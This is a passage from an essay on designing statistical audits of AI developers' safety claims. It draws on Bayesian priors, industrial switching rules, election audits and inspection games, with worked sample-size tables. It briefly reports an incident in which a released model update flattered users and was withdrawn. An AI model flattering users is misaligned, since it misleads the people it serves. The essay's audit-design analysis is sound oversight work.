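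The same idea can be applied to discount weights. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026), a review of methods for using data on patients from earlier trials, describes a power prior in which each earlier trial has its own weight and the weights come from a common distribution. An auditor could likewise give more weight to data from last month's version of a model than to data from a competitor's model.

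The spread is hard to estimate from a few cases. If the rates follow a bell curve and the auditor has measured three models' rates exactly, the 95% interval for the true spread runs from about half to more than six times the observed spread. With 20 models, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.5 times the observed spread. An auditor with only three models can't tell whether the prior should resemble the Beta(20, 980) or the Beta(1, 49) in the earlier ticket example, and those two priors led to very different conclusions from the same five failures.

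Real audits provide even less information than this because each measured rate is uncertain. Three models that each had no failures in 200 tests look identical, although their true failure rates could easily differ by a factor of ten. The models whose results an auditor can borrow are also unlikely to be typical, since most audits so far have been voluntary and careless developers have less reason to volunteer.

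A simple hierarchical model also ignores the order of a company's successive versions. Averaging AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gives an attack rate of about 3%, which would have been a bad forecast for GPT-6 Astra. A model that includes a trend would do better, but two results are too few to estimate a trend reliably.

### Carrying last year's accounts forward

Accountants were discounting old audits before the power prior had a name. Van Batenburg, Kriens and colleagues (1991), in *Audit assurance model and Bayesian discovery sampling*, describe a method developed at the accounting firm Touche Ross Nederland. The auditor starts with the distribution of possible error rates that last year's sample left behind and decides how far it still applies, given the stability of the client's accounting processes. That judgement becomes a weight f between 0 and 1:

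new sample = full sample − f × last year's clean sample

In the first example, last year's auditor found no errors in 59 items, which is enough to establish an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. This year the auditor sets f at 0.7 and needs 19 items to establish the same limit. The auditor can also keep the sample at 59 and use the record to support a stricter limit of 3%. A developer with a good record might prefer the larger sample because it gives a stronger published result for the same amount of work as last year.

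The example fits the ticket claim almost exactly, because the auditor there also wanted to notice if 5% of reviews were missing. At three hours per ticket, reading 19 tickets instead of 59 saves 120 hours. But if f is 1 and the standards are unchanged, the formula requires no new items. Van Batenburg and his co-authors saw no statistical objection to this but recognised that an auditor or an audit firm might find it undesirable.

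Touche Ross planned to base f on scores from an expert system in which auditors rated the design, presence and functioning of a client's internal controls, so f would not depend entirely on intuition. The firm could also check whether a given f was justified. In another example, the auditor needs 598 items for a 0.5% limit, has 299 clean items from last year and sets f at 0.4. The sample falls to 479, so the auditor is in effect assuming that 119 unread items are clean. Van Batenburg and colleagues say this discount is justified if the auditor is already 95% sure that the error rate is below 2.5%.

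They also recommend drawing all 598 items at random, auditing 479 and keeping a list of the other 119. The firm can later have someone audit those 119 to see whether the discount was reasonable. An AI auditor could do the same with the ticket claim by drawing 59 tickets and reading 19. In a few audits each year, a colleague would read the other 40. Over time this would show whether auditors tend to set f too high, and few people would have to take the method on trust. For the request claim, a computer can run the omitted prompts overnight, so there is hardly any reason not to check.

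### Switching rules in factories

Manufacturers often use a track record without calculating a prior. Their sampling standards contain *switching rules*, which make inspection stricter or more lenient depending on recent results. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last version of MIL-STD-105, gives the full conditions for switching.

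| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two of five or fewer consecutive lots rejected |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive lots accepted |
| Normal to reduced | Ten consecutive lots accepted, few defects in total, steady production, and reduced inspection considered desirable |
| Reduced to normal | One lot rejected or only marginally accepted, production irregular or delayed, or other conditions call for it |
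| Tightened to no further acceptance | Five lots rejected during tightened inspection |

For the lot of about 2,000 items in the earlier example, normal inspection tests 125 items and allows five failures. Tightened inspection tests the same number but allows only three, so a lot with 4% faulty items has a 26% chance of passing instead of 62%. Reduced inspection tests 50 items.

The international standard, ISO 2859-1, has nearly the same rules. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a chart that predates the latest edition, a producer qualifies for reduced inspection with a "switching score" of at least 30 and loses that status after one rejected lot. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) describes the purpose as to protect the consumer automatically if quality deteriorates and, at the responsible authority's discretion, to provide an incentive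 if quality is consistently good.

The 2026 edition also adds *skip-lot sampling*, in which inspectors leave some lots uninspected. Both the producer and the product have to qualify first, and inspectors choose at random which lots to skip. A separate standard, ISO 2859-3, had already covered the method. According to its catalogue entry at standards.ie, that standard limits skip-lot sampling to processes whose quality has been markedly better than the acceptable level for a defined period.

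### Which rules suit an AI developer?

These schemes assume a steady stream of similar lots. ISO intends its rules for a continuing series from one producer and one production process, and the Department of Defense wants the items in each lot to be produced under essentially the same conditions. If each model counts as a lot, a developer that releases four major models a year would need two and a half years to collect ten accepted lots, and the tenth model might have little in common with the first.

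The protection would also come too late. If every lot has 4% faulty items, normal inspection has a 63% chance of rejecting at least two of the first five lots. If it does, a factory that ships one lot a day would be under tightened inspection within a week. A developer that releases four models a year would release its fifth a year after its first, and users would have spent that year with the faulty models.

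The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Inspection Procedures* (1995), which reproduces an ISO standard for isolated lots, lists reasons people give for not applying switching rules, though it adds that not all of them may be valid. Two are "our product is special" and intermittent production, and a developer of a few very different models can fairly give both. The standard instead judges each lot alone against a limiting failure rate, much as the zero-failure plan does. It recommends setting this limit to at least three times the desired failure rate, so that good producers have a reasonable chance of passing. For a 1% limit, the developer should aim for a failure rate of about 0.33% or less. The standard still allows the developer's record to count, noting that information about the supplier's quality assurance may play a major part in accepting a single lot.

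Switching rules fit much better where a developer produces a steady stream. ISO says its methods can be used for maintenance records and administrative procedures, which would include incident tickets. With 400 tickets a year, the auditor could treat each month's 33 or so as a lot. After ten good months, the auditor could read fewer tickets and later skip some months at random. If the auditor examined only four months out of twelve, a breakdown confined to one month would have a two-in-three chance of going unnoticed. Traffic to an unchanged model could also form weekly lots, although the military tables don't cover acceptable failure rates below 1 in 10,000.

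Some parts of the rules are useful even for a developer with few releases. A supplier needs ten good lots to earn reduced inspection and loses it after one bad lot, which is sensible when the auditor can't see every change inside a company. Irregular production also ends reduced inspection, even if no one has found a defect. An auditor of AI developers could likewise end reduced inspection after a new training method, a reorganised safety team or a rushed launch.

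### Incidents, revised policies and kept promises

Developers' records from 2025 and 2026 consist largely of incidents that became public, policies that changed and promises that outsiders tried to check. An auditor can rarely add such records to a beta prior as counts of clean and failed tests.

An incident shows that a failure can happen, but an auditor can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many times the system could have failed. One harmful action in 100 agent runs would suggest a failure rate near the request claim's limit, while one in 10 million would be consistent with a much better system. The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard the developer looks for them. A developer that monitors all its internal agents will probably report more incidents than one that monitors a tenth of them, even if its agents behave better.

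After OpenAI withdrew an update that flattered users, the incident was weak evidence about how often the restored model flattered people, but it was still good evidence about the release process, which had approved a faulty model. If the company then adds a test for flattery, the auditor has a reason to discount the incident when judging whether the process would catch flattery, but not when judging whether it would catch other faults. The factory rules are a reasonable guide. After five rejections under tightened inspection, a producer has to correct the cause, and inspection then resumes at the tightened level.

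A revised policy can make a record of compliance less informative. Suppose the developer in the ticket claim used to promise a review within a week and now promises one within a month. Last year's clean record is strong evidence that it can meet the new promise, but a clean record next year will be only weak evidence that it could still meet the old one. Real policies may contain exceptions that are harder to evaluate. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An auditor should therefore record which version of a policy applied at the time, and keep separate counts of the promises the developer kept, broke, and withdrew before they were due.

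Public checks of companies' promises often measure what a company has published rather than what it has done. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on commitments made in 2023. The average company earned only about half the available points, and eleven received none for securing their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. But the scores came from public disclosures, and a company can have good security without describing it. An auditor should therefore respond to a low score by asking for evidence, because the score alone is a weak reason to assume the company broke its commitments.

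A narrower check can be more informative. SecureBio disclosed that it got four business days with GPT-6 Astra instead of the agreed five. The promise was specific, and SecureBio saw first-hand whether it was kept. One missing day reveals little about how the model behaves, so it belongs in the prior for claims about how OpenAI treats evaluators.

### Should a disclosed incident count against the developer?

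If an auditor demands more tests after every disclosed incident, developers can shorten their audits by not disclosing incidents. Whether disclosure should lower the auditor's trust at all depends on which developers tend to disclose.

Suppose a developer is either careful or careless, and the auditor initially considers both equally likely. A careful developer has a 30% chance of a serious incident in a given year, and a careless one has a 60% chance. The table shows the probability that the developer is careful after the auditor sees a disclosure or hears nothing.

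| Share of incidents disclosed by careful and careless developers | Careful, given a disclosure | Careful, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 67% | 46% |
| 80% and 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 100% and 100% | 33% | 64% |

In the top row, a disclosure is evidence that the developer is careful. Careless companies have twice as many incidents but report so few of them that most disclosures come from careful companies. In the middle row, careless companies report a larger share of their incidents, so a disclosure is evidence of carelessness. If every company discloses every incident, for example because regulators enforce a law requiring it, only the number of incidents matters, and a developer that reports none is more likely to be careful. These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones directly because concealed incidents are missing from the data.

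If a disclosed harmful answer came from a random sample of the present model's traffic, it belongs in the estimate of the failure rate no matter who reported it. The auditor can instead adjust its separate judgement of the company's honesty, which affects how much of the company's other evidence to accept without checking.

The auditor can also discourage concealment by requiring extra tests when it is discovered. In the beta calculation, one earlier failure adds 174 tests if it counts in full. If outsiders discover one in five concealed failures, a developer that cares only about the length of its audits will prefer to disclose when the penalty for a discovered concealment is at least 174/0.2, or 870, extra tests. The auditor should publish this penalty as a rule in advance and keep it out of the prior, because the prior is supposed to express what the auditor believes and the penalty is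 a deterrent.

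## What if the prior is wrong or disputed?

If an auditor counts 200 old clean tests in full, 98 new ones are enough for the request claim. But suppose the latest update raised the rate of harmful answers to 1%, so the old tests no longer apply. The chance of 98 harmless answers in a row is then 0.99^98, or 37%, compared with 5% for the full 299 tests.

The auditor can't detect this from the calculation, which gives a 95% probability that the claim is true after 98 clean tests, whatever the real failure rate. Without the old tests, 98 clean results support only an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate.

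### Stating only part of a belief

A full prior usually specifies more than the auditor knows. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. A Beta(1, 693) prior matches this belief, but it also implies a 99.9% probability that the rate is below 1%, so the request claim would need no tests. The 99.9% comes from the shape of the beta curve, because the auditor never judged how likely rates above 1% are.

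Conservative Bayesian inference, which software engineers have developed since 2011 for safety-critical systems, avoids this. The assessor states only the part of the belief that the evidence supports, then uses the prior least favorable to the claim among those consistent with that part. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives the general solution. For the request claim, let θ be the auditor's probability that the rate is at most 0.1%.

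1. The probability θ belongs somewhere between 0 and 0.1%. Within that range, a clean run is least likely at 0.1%, so the worst prior puts all of θ there.
2. The remaining 1 − θ belongs somewhere above 0.1%. The claim is true for any rate up to 1%, so the worst prior puts the rest just above 1%, where the claim is false but a clean run is still as likely as possible.
3. After n clean tests, the odds that the claim is true are θ/(1 − θ) × (0.999/0.99)^n.
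4. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Solving for n gives

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / ln(0.999/0.99)

The last column of the table shows how often a model with a failure rate of 1% would pass.

| Belief that the rate is at most 0.1% (θ) | Clean tests needed | Consumer's risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 447 | 1% |
| 50% | 326 | 4% |
| 75% | 204 | 13% |
| 90% | 83 | 43% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

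At θ = 50%, the auditor needs 326 tests to pass a model that never fails, compared with 299 under the zero-failure plan. Wald's sequential test also passes such a model at test 326, because it compares the same two rates and stops at the same odds.

The method is conservative only about the parts of the prior that the auditor left unstated, so it can't detect a mistake in the parts the auditor did state. If the auditor puts θ at 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%, the probability that the claim is true after the 83 clean tests is 68%.

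A single harmful answer also reduces the auditor's confidence in the claim to zero, and further clean tests can't restore it. This happens because the worst prior now places probability θ on a failure rate of exactly zero instead of 0.1%, and the harmful answer has ruled out a rate of zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025) defend a similar result in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They argue that it shows the stated beliefs were too weak to support a claim once a failure had occurred. To avoid this result, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. If the auditor at θ = 90% can rule out rates below 0.01%, one failure raises the required sample from 83 tests to 539.

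### When more clean tests lower confidence

These calculations assume independent tests. An auditor who is fairly but not completely sure of this can include the doubt in the prior. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) does this with a model that has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is larger, failures come in runs, and so do clean results. In the extreme case, every test repeats the first result, and an AI model with a 1% failure rate has a 99% chance of a clean run of any length.

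Suppose the auditor of the request claim has a θ of 90% but thinks there is a 5% chance that results cluster. The worst prior assigns this 5% to the extreme case, with a failure rate just above 1%.

| Clean tests | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 83 | 92% |
| 220 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 11% |

The probability peaks at 93% and then falls, so the auditor never reaches 95%. If the doubt were 1% instead of 5%, 100 clean tests would be enough.

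The fall is reasonable because a model with a failure rate of 0.1% would have less than a 1% chance of answering 5,000 independent requests without a failure. A clean run that long is better evidence of a fault in the test, such as a judge that overlooks harmful answers or prompts that are too easy.

Salako and Zhao used three beta priors and a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, a figure from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. A demand is an occasion on which the safety system has to act. With a 5% doubt of this kind, confidence followed the same pattern under all three priors, rising to a peak and then falling towards zero. A suspicion that failures and successes alternate made no noticeable difference.

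Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can matter. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives an example in which a system handles 100,000 demands without a failure. Assuming independence, the 99% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.0047%. With a 0.35% doubt about independence, the bound is 10%. The same paper shows that a few isolated failures can eventually lead to more confidence than a clean record, because they rule out the extreme case. An AI auditor can reduce the doubt directly by testing the judge on answers known to be harmful.

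### How much a familiar prior assumes

Salako and Muhammad measured how much the shape of a uniform prior affects the number of demands required. Under that prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99% probability that software will handle the next 46 correctly. They then looked for the worst prior that assigns the same probabilities as the uniform prior to three ranges of failure rates. Under the worst prior, the same claim required between 39,294 and 46,861 failure-free demands, depending on where they drew the boundaries between ranges. Two other claims that also need 4,602 demands under the uniform prior required as many as 51,882 in the worst case.

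Part of this tenfold increase comes from the choice of ranges. The highest range started at 1 in 10,000 or lower and contained almost all of the probability, which left the worst prior largely unconstrained. With more and narrower ranges, the required sample size would approach that of the uniform prior. An auditor can therefore use a smaller sample by specifying the belief in more detail, provided evidence supports each detail.

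Salako and Muhammad also warn that no prior is conservative for every claim. The worst prior for "the failure rate is at most 1%" is generally not the worst for "the next 100 answers will be harmless", so an auditor who checks both claims has to find the worst prior for each.

### A prior only for claims that pass

Because the causes of bad lots are unpredictable, Govindaraju and Jones propose a *partially specified prior* that covers only good lots. Inspectors first accept or reject the lot under a fixed sampling plan. If they accept it, they use this prior to calculate how likely the lot is to be free of faults.

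In one example, an inspector finds no faults in 125 items from a lot of 3,200. With a uniform prior on the number of faulty items, the probability that the whole lot is faultless is 3.9%. If the inspector instead expects 0.05% of the items in a good lot to be faulty, the probability that the other 3,075 items are also faultless is 0.9995^3,075, or 21.5%.

Almost none of that 21.5% comes from the inspection, because the same assumption gives 20.2% beforehand. Mood's result applies again because the prior treats the fault rate of good lots as known.

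A poor sampling plan can also make the method unsafe. For the ticket claim, suppose a good company misses 0.1% of reviews, a bad one has missed 20 of the 400, and the auditor thinks the company is equally likely to be either.

| Tickets read, all properly reviewed | Bad company would pass | No missing reviews, if the auditor ignores bad companies | No missing reviews, if the auditor includes them |
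|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5% | 71% | 67% |
| 10 | 60% | 68% | 42% |

Leaving out the bad companies makes little difference after 55 tickets, because few of them would have passed, but it makes the result far too favourable after only ten. So a partially specified prior can help describe a claim that has passed a strict test, but it does not justify a shorter test.

### A prior that both sides can accept

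Developers and regulators may disagree about the prior even if both are honest. Sewell (2023), in *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets*, suggests that they first share their data and try to agree. If they can't, each writes down a prior, and the analysis gives each one a weight of one half. After the test, the weights become proportional to how probable each prior made the results, so the prior that predicted them better gains weight.

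Sewell's example is a device that must survive a drop at least 90% of the time. Under the regulator's prior, the probability that the device meets this requirement is only 20%. The manufacturer has dropped 100 similar devices without breaking one and uses a Beta prior that puts the probability at 99.998%, so no testing would be needed. Sewell simulated 100 bad factories, whose devices survive 85% of drops, and 100 good ones, whose devices survive 95%. A factory passed when the probability that it met the requirement exceeded 95%.

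| | Regulator's prior alone | Equal mixture | Equal mixture, but regulator uses a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops needed if nothing breaks | 28 | 17 | 8 |
| Bad factories that passed | 0 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Average drops for a good factory | 162 | 99 | 33 |

The regulator does worst with the uniform prior, although that prior looks stricter. It implies that half of all manufacturers make devices that break at least half the time. A few intact devices make this implausible, so most of the weight shifts to the manufacturer's prior. The manufacturer can also hurt itself by exaggerating. If it claims that its devices never break, one broken device reduces the weight of its prior to zero and leaves only the regulator's prior.

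The same thing happens with the request claim. Suppose the developer proposes a Beta(1, 201) prior, based on 200 old clean tests. If the regulator answers with a uniform prior, the audit needs 106 clean tests under the mixture of the two priors, only eight more than under the developer's prior alone. If the regulator instead answers with Beta(2, 98), which has a mean failure rate of about 2%, the audit needs 201. A regulator who wants protection should therefore choose a prior that describes a plausible bad model rather than a terrible one.

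Sewell concludes that the mixture saves work without harming accuracy as long as both sides are realistic. His larger simulations support the claim about work better than the claim about accuracy. Compared with the regulator's prior alone, the mixture reduced the average number of drops for good factories by 39%, but the number of bad factories that passed rose from 5 to 30 out of 379. Sewell accepts this because those 30 were still only about 5% of all passes. When he tested factories just below the limit, with a survival rate of 89%, 106 of 521 passed. He calls that scenario extremely unrealistic, but it may be less so for an AI developer who knows the limit and stops improving the model once it seems good enough.

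### Two kinds of 5% in election audits

Whether 30 bad factories are too many depends on which error rate matters: the share of passes that are wrong or the share of bad factories that pass. Election auditors have studied this choice closely. They draw ballots at random and check by hand whether the announced winner really won. If the evidence is too weak, they draw more, and if it stays too weak, they eventually count every ballot.

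A *risk-limiting audit* guarantees that a wrong result has at most a set chance, such as 5%, of avoiding a full count, however the votes were cast. A *Bayesian audit* stops when the "upset probability", the posterior probability that the announced winner lost, is low enough. Vora (2019), in *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections*, describes the upset probability as a weighted average of the risks for different possible vote counts. In a close election the true risk can be higher than this average, and nobody can tell whether it is, because the true count is unknown.

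For example, suppose 100 developers with clean records make the request claim and are audited under the 98-test plan. Ninety have a failure rate of 0.1%, and ten have slipped to 1%. On average, about 82 of the good developers and four of the bad ones pass, so only 4% of the passes are wrong, although each bad developer had a 37% chance of passing. If 50 developers had slipped instead of ten, 29% of the passes would be wrong, but each bad developer's chance of passing would still be 37%.

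Auditors can still use a prior and keep the guarantee. Huang, Rivest and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods*, show how to calibrate a Bayesian audit of a two-candidate election:

1. Choose a prior.
2. Find the wrong result that is hardest to detect. In an election, this is a tie.
3. Calculate how often the audit would confirm that result under a given limit on the upset probability.
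4. Tighten the limit until this happens no more than 5% of the time.

With 20,000 ballots, a maximum sample of 2,000 and a uniform prior, the auditors could stop only once the upset probability fell to 0.2%, so a 5% limit would have been far too loose.

For the request claim, the hardest case is a failure rate of 1%. The auditor with 200 old clean tests then still needs 299 new ones. By that point, the posterior probability that the claim is false is 0.99^500, or 0.7%, so the calibrated limit is 0.7% instead of 5%. Vora instead builds the hardest case into the prior by assigning all the probability of a wrong result to the narrowest possible defeat. With such a prior, a limit on the upset probability also limits the risk.

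Calibration removes the saving in sample size that made the prior attractive, but it also makes a bad prior much less dangerous. Huang and colleagues compared two settings of a risk-limiting method that works like a Bayesian audit, one assuming that the winner had 70% of the vote and the other 55%. When the true share was 70%, the first setting needed 37 ballots on average and the second needed 85. When the true share was 55%, the first needed 1,592 and the second 562. Both settings kept the risk of accepting a false result at about 5%, so the wrong guess meant checking more ballots but did not increase that risk.

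Election auditors can accept this because they can fall back on a full count. The auditor of the ticket claim can also do a full count, by reading all 400 tickets. The auditor of the request claim has no such fallback, so an audit that runs out of time has to end without a pass.

### The case against priors in public assurance, and the reply

People who rely on a safety audit usually have no say in the auditor's prior, but they bear the consequences if the auditor trusted the developer too much. Frequentists therefore want a guarantee that holds for every developer, including any the auditor misjudged. They can also cite Sewell's own analysis, which shows that with unlimited testing, a factory just below the required standard will almost certainly pass his Bayesian test eventually.

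Sewell replies that users want to know the probability that the claim is true given the results, which this guarantee does not provide. Readers can easily mistake a frequentist's "95% confidence" for that probability.

He adds that frequentists also need prior knowledge, because they have to guess the true failure rate to choose a sample size at which a good product will probably pass. In one of his examples, where a product had to meet 224 separate requirements, a fixed-size frequentist test needed over 3,000 times as much data as the Bayesian one to pass 99% of good factories. However, the comparison favors the Bayesian test because it passed 16% of the factories that were bad on a given requirement, while the frequentist test limited that figure to 5%.

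Sewell's reply is convincing when a developer is deciding what to fix next, because the person who chooses the prior also suffers the consequences of a mistake. It is weaker for a public verdict, where those are different people. In that case, the auditor has good reason to base the pass on a guaranteed consumer's risk and to report the posterior probability next to it for readers who want to know how likely the claim is to be true.

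### Practical safeguards

An auditor who wants to give some credit for a good record can limit the damage if the record turns out to be misleading.

**A minimum sample.** If the auditor runs at least 200 tests of the request claim, the consumer's risk at a 1% failure rate is at most 13%, however favourable the prior. Huang and colleagues tried a minimum of 300 ballots with the uniform prior. In a close election, where the winner had 52% of the vote, the average sample fell slightly, from 1,623 ballots to 1,547, because the audit could no longer stop early by luck, so a looser limit was enough. When the winner had 70%, the average rose from 46 to 300.

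**A cap on credit.** A fixed minimum suits only one tolerable rate. If the developer claims a rate below 0.1%, 200 tests would let a model at exactly that rate pass 82% of the time. The auditor can instead require that new tests make up at least a share s of the full zero-failure sample. With a full-sample risk of 5%, the consumer's risk is then at most

0.05^s

for any tolerable rate. If at least three quarters of the tests must be new, the risk is at most 11%. If half must be new, it is 22%, and if a third, 37%. A regulator can decide how much extra risk a good record is worth and read off the cap.

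The auditor can use a sensitivity table to show how the conclusion changes with the prior. The table below assumes 200 new tests of the request claim and no failures.

| Assumption before the tests | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate equally plausible | 87% |
| Claim as likely true as false, Beta(1, 69) | 93% |
| 200 old clean tests, each counted as half | 95% |
| 200 old clean tests, counted in full | 98% |
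| Worst prior with θ = 50% | 86% |
| Worst prior with θ = 90% | 98% |
| Worst prior with θ = 90% and a 5% doubt about independence | 93% |

If the pass mark is 95%, the verdict here depends on which prior is used. After 326 clean tests, every row except the last would be at 95% or higher, so most disagreements about the prior would no longer affect the verdict. The last row would still be at 93%, in which case the auditor should examine the test procedure before running more prompts.

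**Results with and without the prior.** Even an auditor who keeps the prior confidential during the audit can publish the results with and without it afterwards. For the 200 clean tests, the report could state that the new sample alone puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1.5%, and that a model with a failure rate of 1% would have passed 13% of the time. It could add that the claim has a 98% probability of being true if the 200 old tests count in full. Readers who don't trust the old tests can ignore the 98% figure.

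## What changes when the developer can anticipate the audit?

An AI developer can learn how its auditor works, and its staff may take that into account when they decide how carefully to review incidents or how long to test a model. In a factory lot, by contrast, the number of faulty parts is already fixed when the inspector arrives, and it would be the same whether the inspector planned to test 50 parts or 500. Acceptance sampling depends on this assumption, and so does a prior based on earlier lots.

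Even if the developer anticipates the audit, a model with a 1% failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing the 299-test plan, whatever the reason for that rate, provided the auditor picks the requests at random and the answers come from the model that users get. But a prior based on the company's past behavior may no longer hold. If the company behaved well because it expected thorough audits, its clean record is weak evidence of how it will behave once it expects light ones.

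Mathematicians use *inspection games* to study situations in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) separates these games from quality control because no adversary acts strategically in a factory. The field grew out of arms control in the 1960s and now also covers accounting and environmental protection. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats an inspection as a statistical test whose data the inspected party can manipulate.

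### How many tests deter a violation?

Suppose a developer could save money by releasing a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time while claiming a lower rate. Count the saving as 1. If the auditor finds a harmful answer, the developer loses P instead, perhaps through a fine or a delayed launch. An honest developer gains and loses nothing. If D is the probability of detection, the expected gain from the violation is

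(1 − D) × 1 − D × P

The violation stops being profitable when

D ≥ 1/(1 + P)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty. If 1% of requests produce a failure and the auditor tests n random requests, the probability of finding at least one failure is D = 1 − 0.99^n. The auditor can use this to work out how many tests are enough to deter the developer.

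| Penalty as a multiple of the gain (P) | Detection probability needed | Tests needed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/19 | 95% | 299 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 69 | 4.2% |
| 9 | 10% | 11 | 24% |
| 99 | 1% | 1 | 95% |

If the penalty equals the gain from a violation, 69 tests are enough to deter a developer, and if it is nine times the gain, 11 are enough. The full 299 tests would deter a developer even if the penalty were only a nineteenth of the gain.

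For the ticket claim, suppose the company saves the same amount with every review it skips, and loses as much if caught as it would save by skipping 99. To deter it from skipping even one review, the auditor needs a 1 in 100 chance of catching it, which means reading four of the 400 tickets. Skipping more reviews would save more but also make detection more likely, and four tickets are enough to deter the company from skipping any number of reviews. Reading them takes 12 hours, at three hours a ticket, compared with the 165 hours the auditor needed to establish that fewer than 20 reviews were missing.

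False alarms weaken deterrence, because a developer who may be punished anyway has less reason to behave. Suppose an honest developer has a failure rate of 0.1% and suffers the same loss as a dishonest one if the sample contains a harmful answer. The required number of tests then rises from 69 to 77 for P = 1, and from 11 to 12 for P = 9. The correction is small here, but it grows as the honest developer's failure rate approaches the limit.

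The auditor also has to carry out the tests. In one of Avenhaus's models, where false alarms harm both sides, an inspector who felt sure of compliance would prefer not to inspect, and the inspected party would then gain from violations again. His solution is for the inspector to credibly announce a strategy in advance, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership.

Inspectors are tempted to save effort. In *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance*, Baris, Gupta and Araral had 164 people in India, Singapore and Kazakhstan play an inspection game. Those playing regulators chose a cheap audit with a low chance of detection in over 60% of rounds. Those playing firms still complied far more often than the theory predicts for people who care only about their average winnings.

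### Why a deterrent sample proves so little

A sample that is large enough to deter a violation can still be far too small to show that none took place. After 11 clean tests, the sample alone leaves open a failure rate of up to 24%, and a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 11 tests 90% of the time. Anyone who believes the request claim after such an audit must therefore rely on the argument that cheating would have been irrational.

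That argument depends on a good estimate of P, which is hard for outsiders to make. A developer racing a competitor may care more about launching a few weeks earlier than about any fine it expects to pay. If the auditor assumes that P is 9 when it is really 1, the 11 tests will not deter the developer.

Deterrence also works only on choices. The threat of an audit can't stop a training run from introducing a fault by accident, although it does give the developer a reason to look for such faults. Avenhaus models ticket inspections on public transport where some passengers own a monthly pass but leave it at home, and finds that these honest mistakes make no significant difference to the results. That is less reassuring for AI audits than for a transport company that mainly wants its fares, because a harmful answer does the same damage whether or not anyone at the developer meant to allow it.

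A public verdict on a safety claim needs a sample that can support a conclusion. A sample meant to deter false claims is more useful for claims the auditor would otherwise not check, such as the dozens of minor statements in a system card. The audit report should describe those claims as spot-checked rather than verified.

### Should every inspected party face the same standard?

The required detection probability depends on what the inspected party stands to gain and lose, so auditors may need different sample sizes for two developers with equally good records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has long debated a similar problem.

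Avenhaus and Krieger explain that inspectors can turn a single state's incentives into one technical number, the detection probability that makes compliance worthwhile, and plan their work around it. No single number works for several states with different incentives. Avenhaus and Krieger say that IAEA administrators tried to use one anyway and claimed to have good reasons. The American statistician Carl Bennett objected, "They are looking for a technical solution of a political problem."

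The formula gives a reason to take state-specific factors into account. A uniform standard wastes effort on countries with little to gain from a violation, fails to deter those with a lot to gain, or both. Avenhaus cites a related result that inspectors who divide their effort among several areas should put more of it into the areas where violations are more profitable.

Administrators also have reason to prefer a common level for all countries. To set a different level for each country, someone has to judge how much its government wants a bomb and how much it fears sanctions. That government will dispute the judgement, and other governments may try to influence it. A common level may be less efficient, but nobody has to defend it as a judgement of a particular country's motives.

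Officials have also complained that game theorists always assume a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by cheating. An auditor can give the same reply to a client who feels insulted by the calculation.

An auditor of AI developers could set a common minimum based on the most tempted company. If P is 1 for one developer and 9 for another, both would face at least 69 tests. The auditor could then add tests in circumstances that anyone can observe, such as when a large contract depends on the claim. This avoids ranking companies by their supposed honesty, but it gives the second developer 58 unnecessary tests. That is a small burden when the tests are requests that a script can run overnight, but it may not be when they are tickets.

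### Earning a discount and spending it

Relying on a company's track record seems to avoid the need to judge its motives, because the company's actions determine how it is treated. Economists have studied this idea since the 1980s, partly to explain a puzzle about pollution control in the United States. *Regulatory dealing* describes how the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes, and how a firm it does pursue can expect a penalty well below the cost of compliance. By the formula above, most firms should cheat, yet they comply much of the time.

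In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington showed that basing inspections on a firm's past compliance could explain why firms often comply even when inspections are rare and fines are small. A firm caught in a violation loses more than the fine if it also faces stricter inspection afterwards. *The Harrington Paradox Squared* notes that the puzzle is now named after him. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation, in which the agency tolerates violations in some areas to obtain more compliance in others. *The Harrington Paradox Squared* proposes that regulators also consider whether a firm has adopted cleaner technology, which would reward a change that is harder to reverse than good behaviour.

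For an AI auditor, the good news is that a discount can itself deter. If a developer values its shorter audits, the threat of losing them adds to P. The bad news is what happens while the discount lasts. Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, describe a scheme that Landsberger and Meilijson proposed for tax audits in 1982:

1. Taxpayers are in either a lightly inspected group or a heavily inspected one.
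2. An inspector who finds that someone has complied puts that person in the light group.
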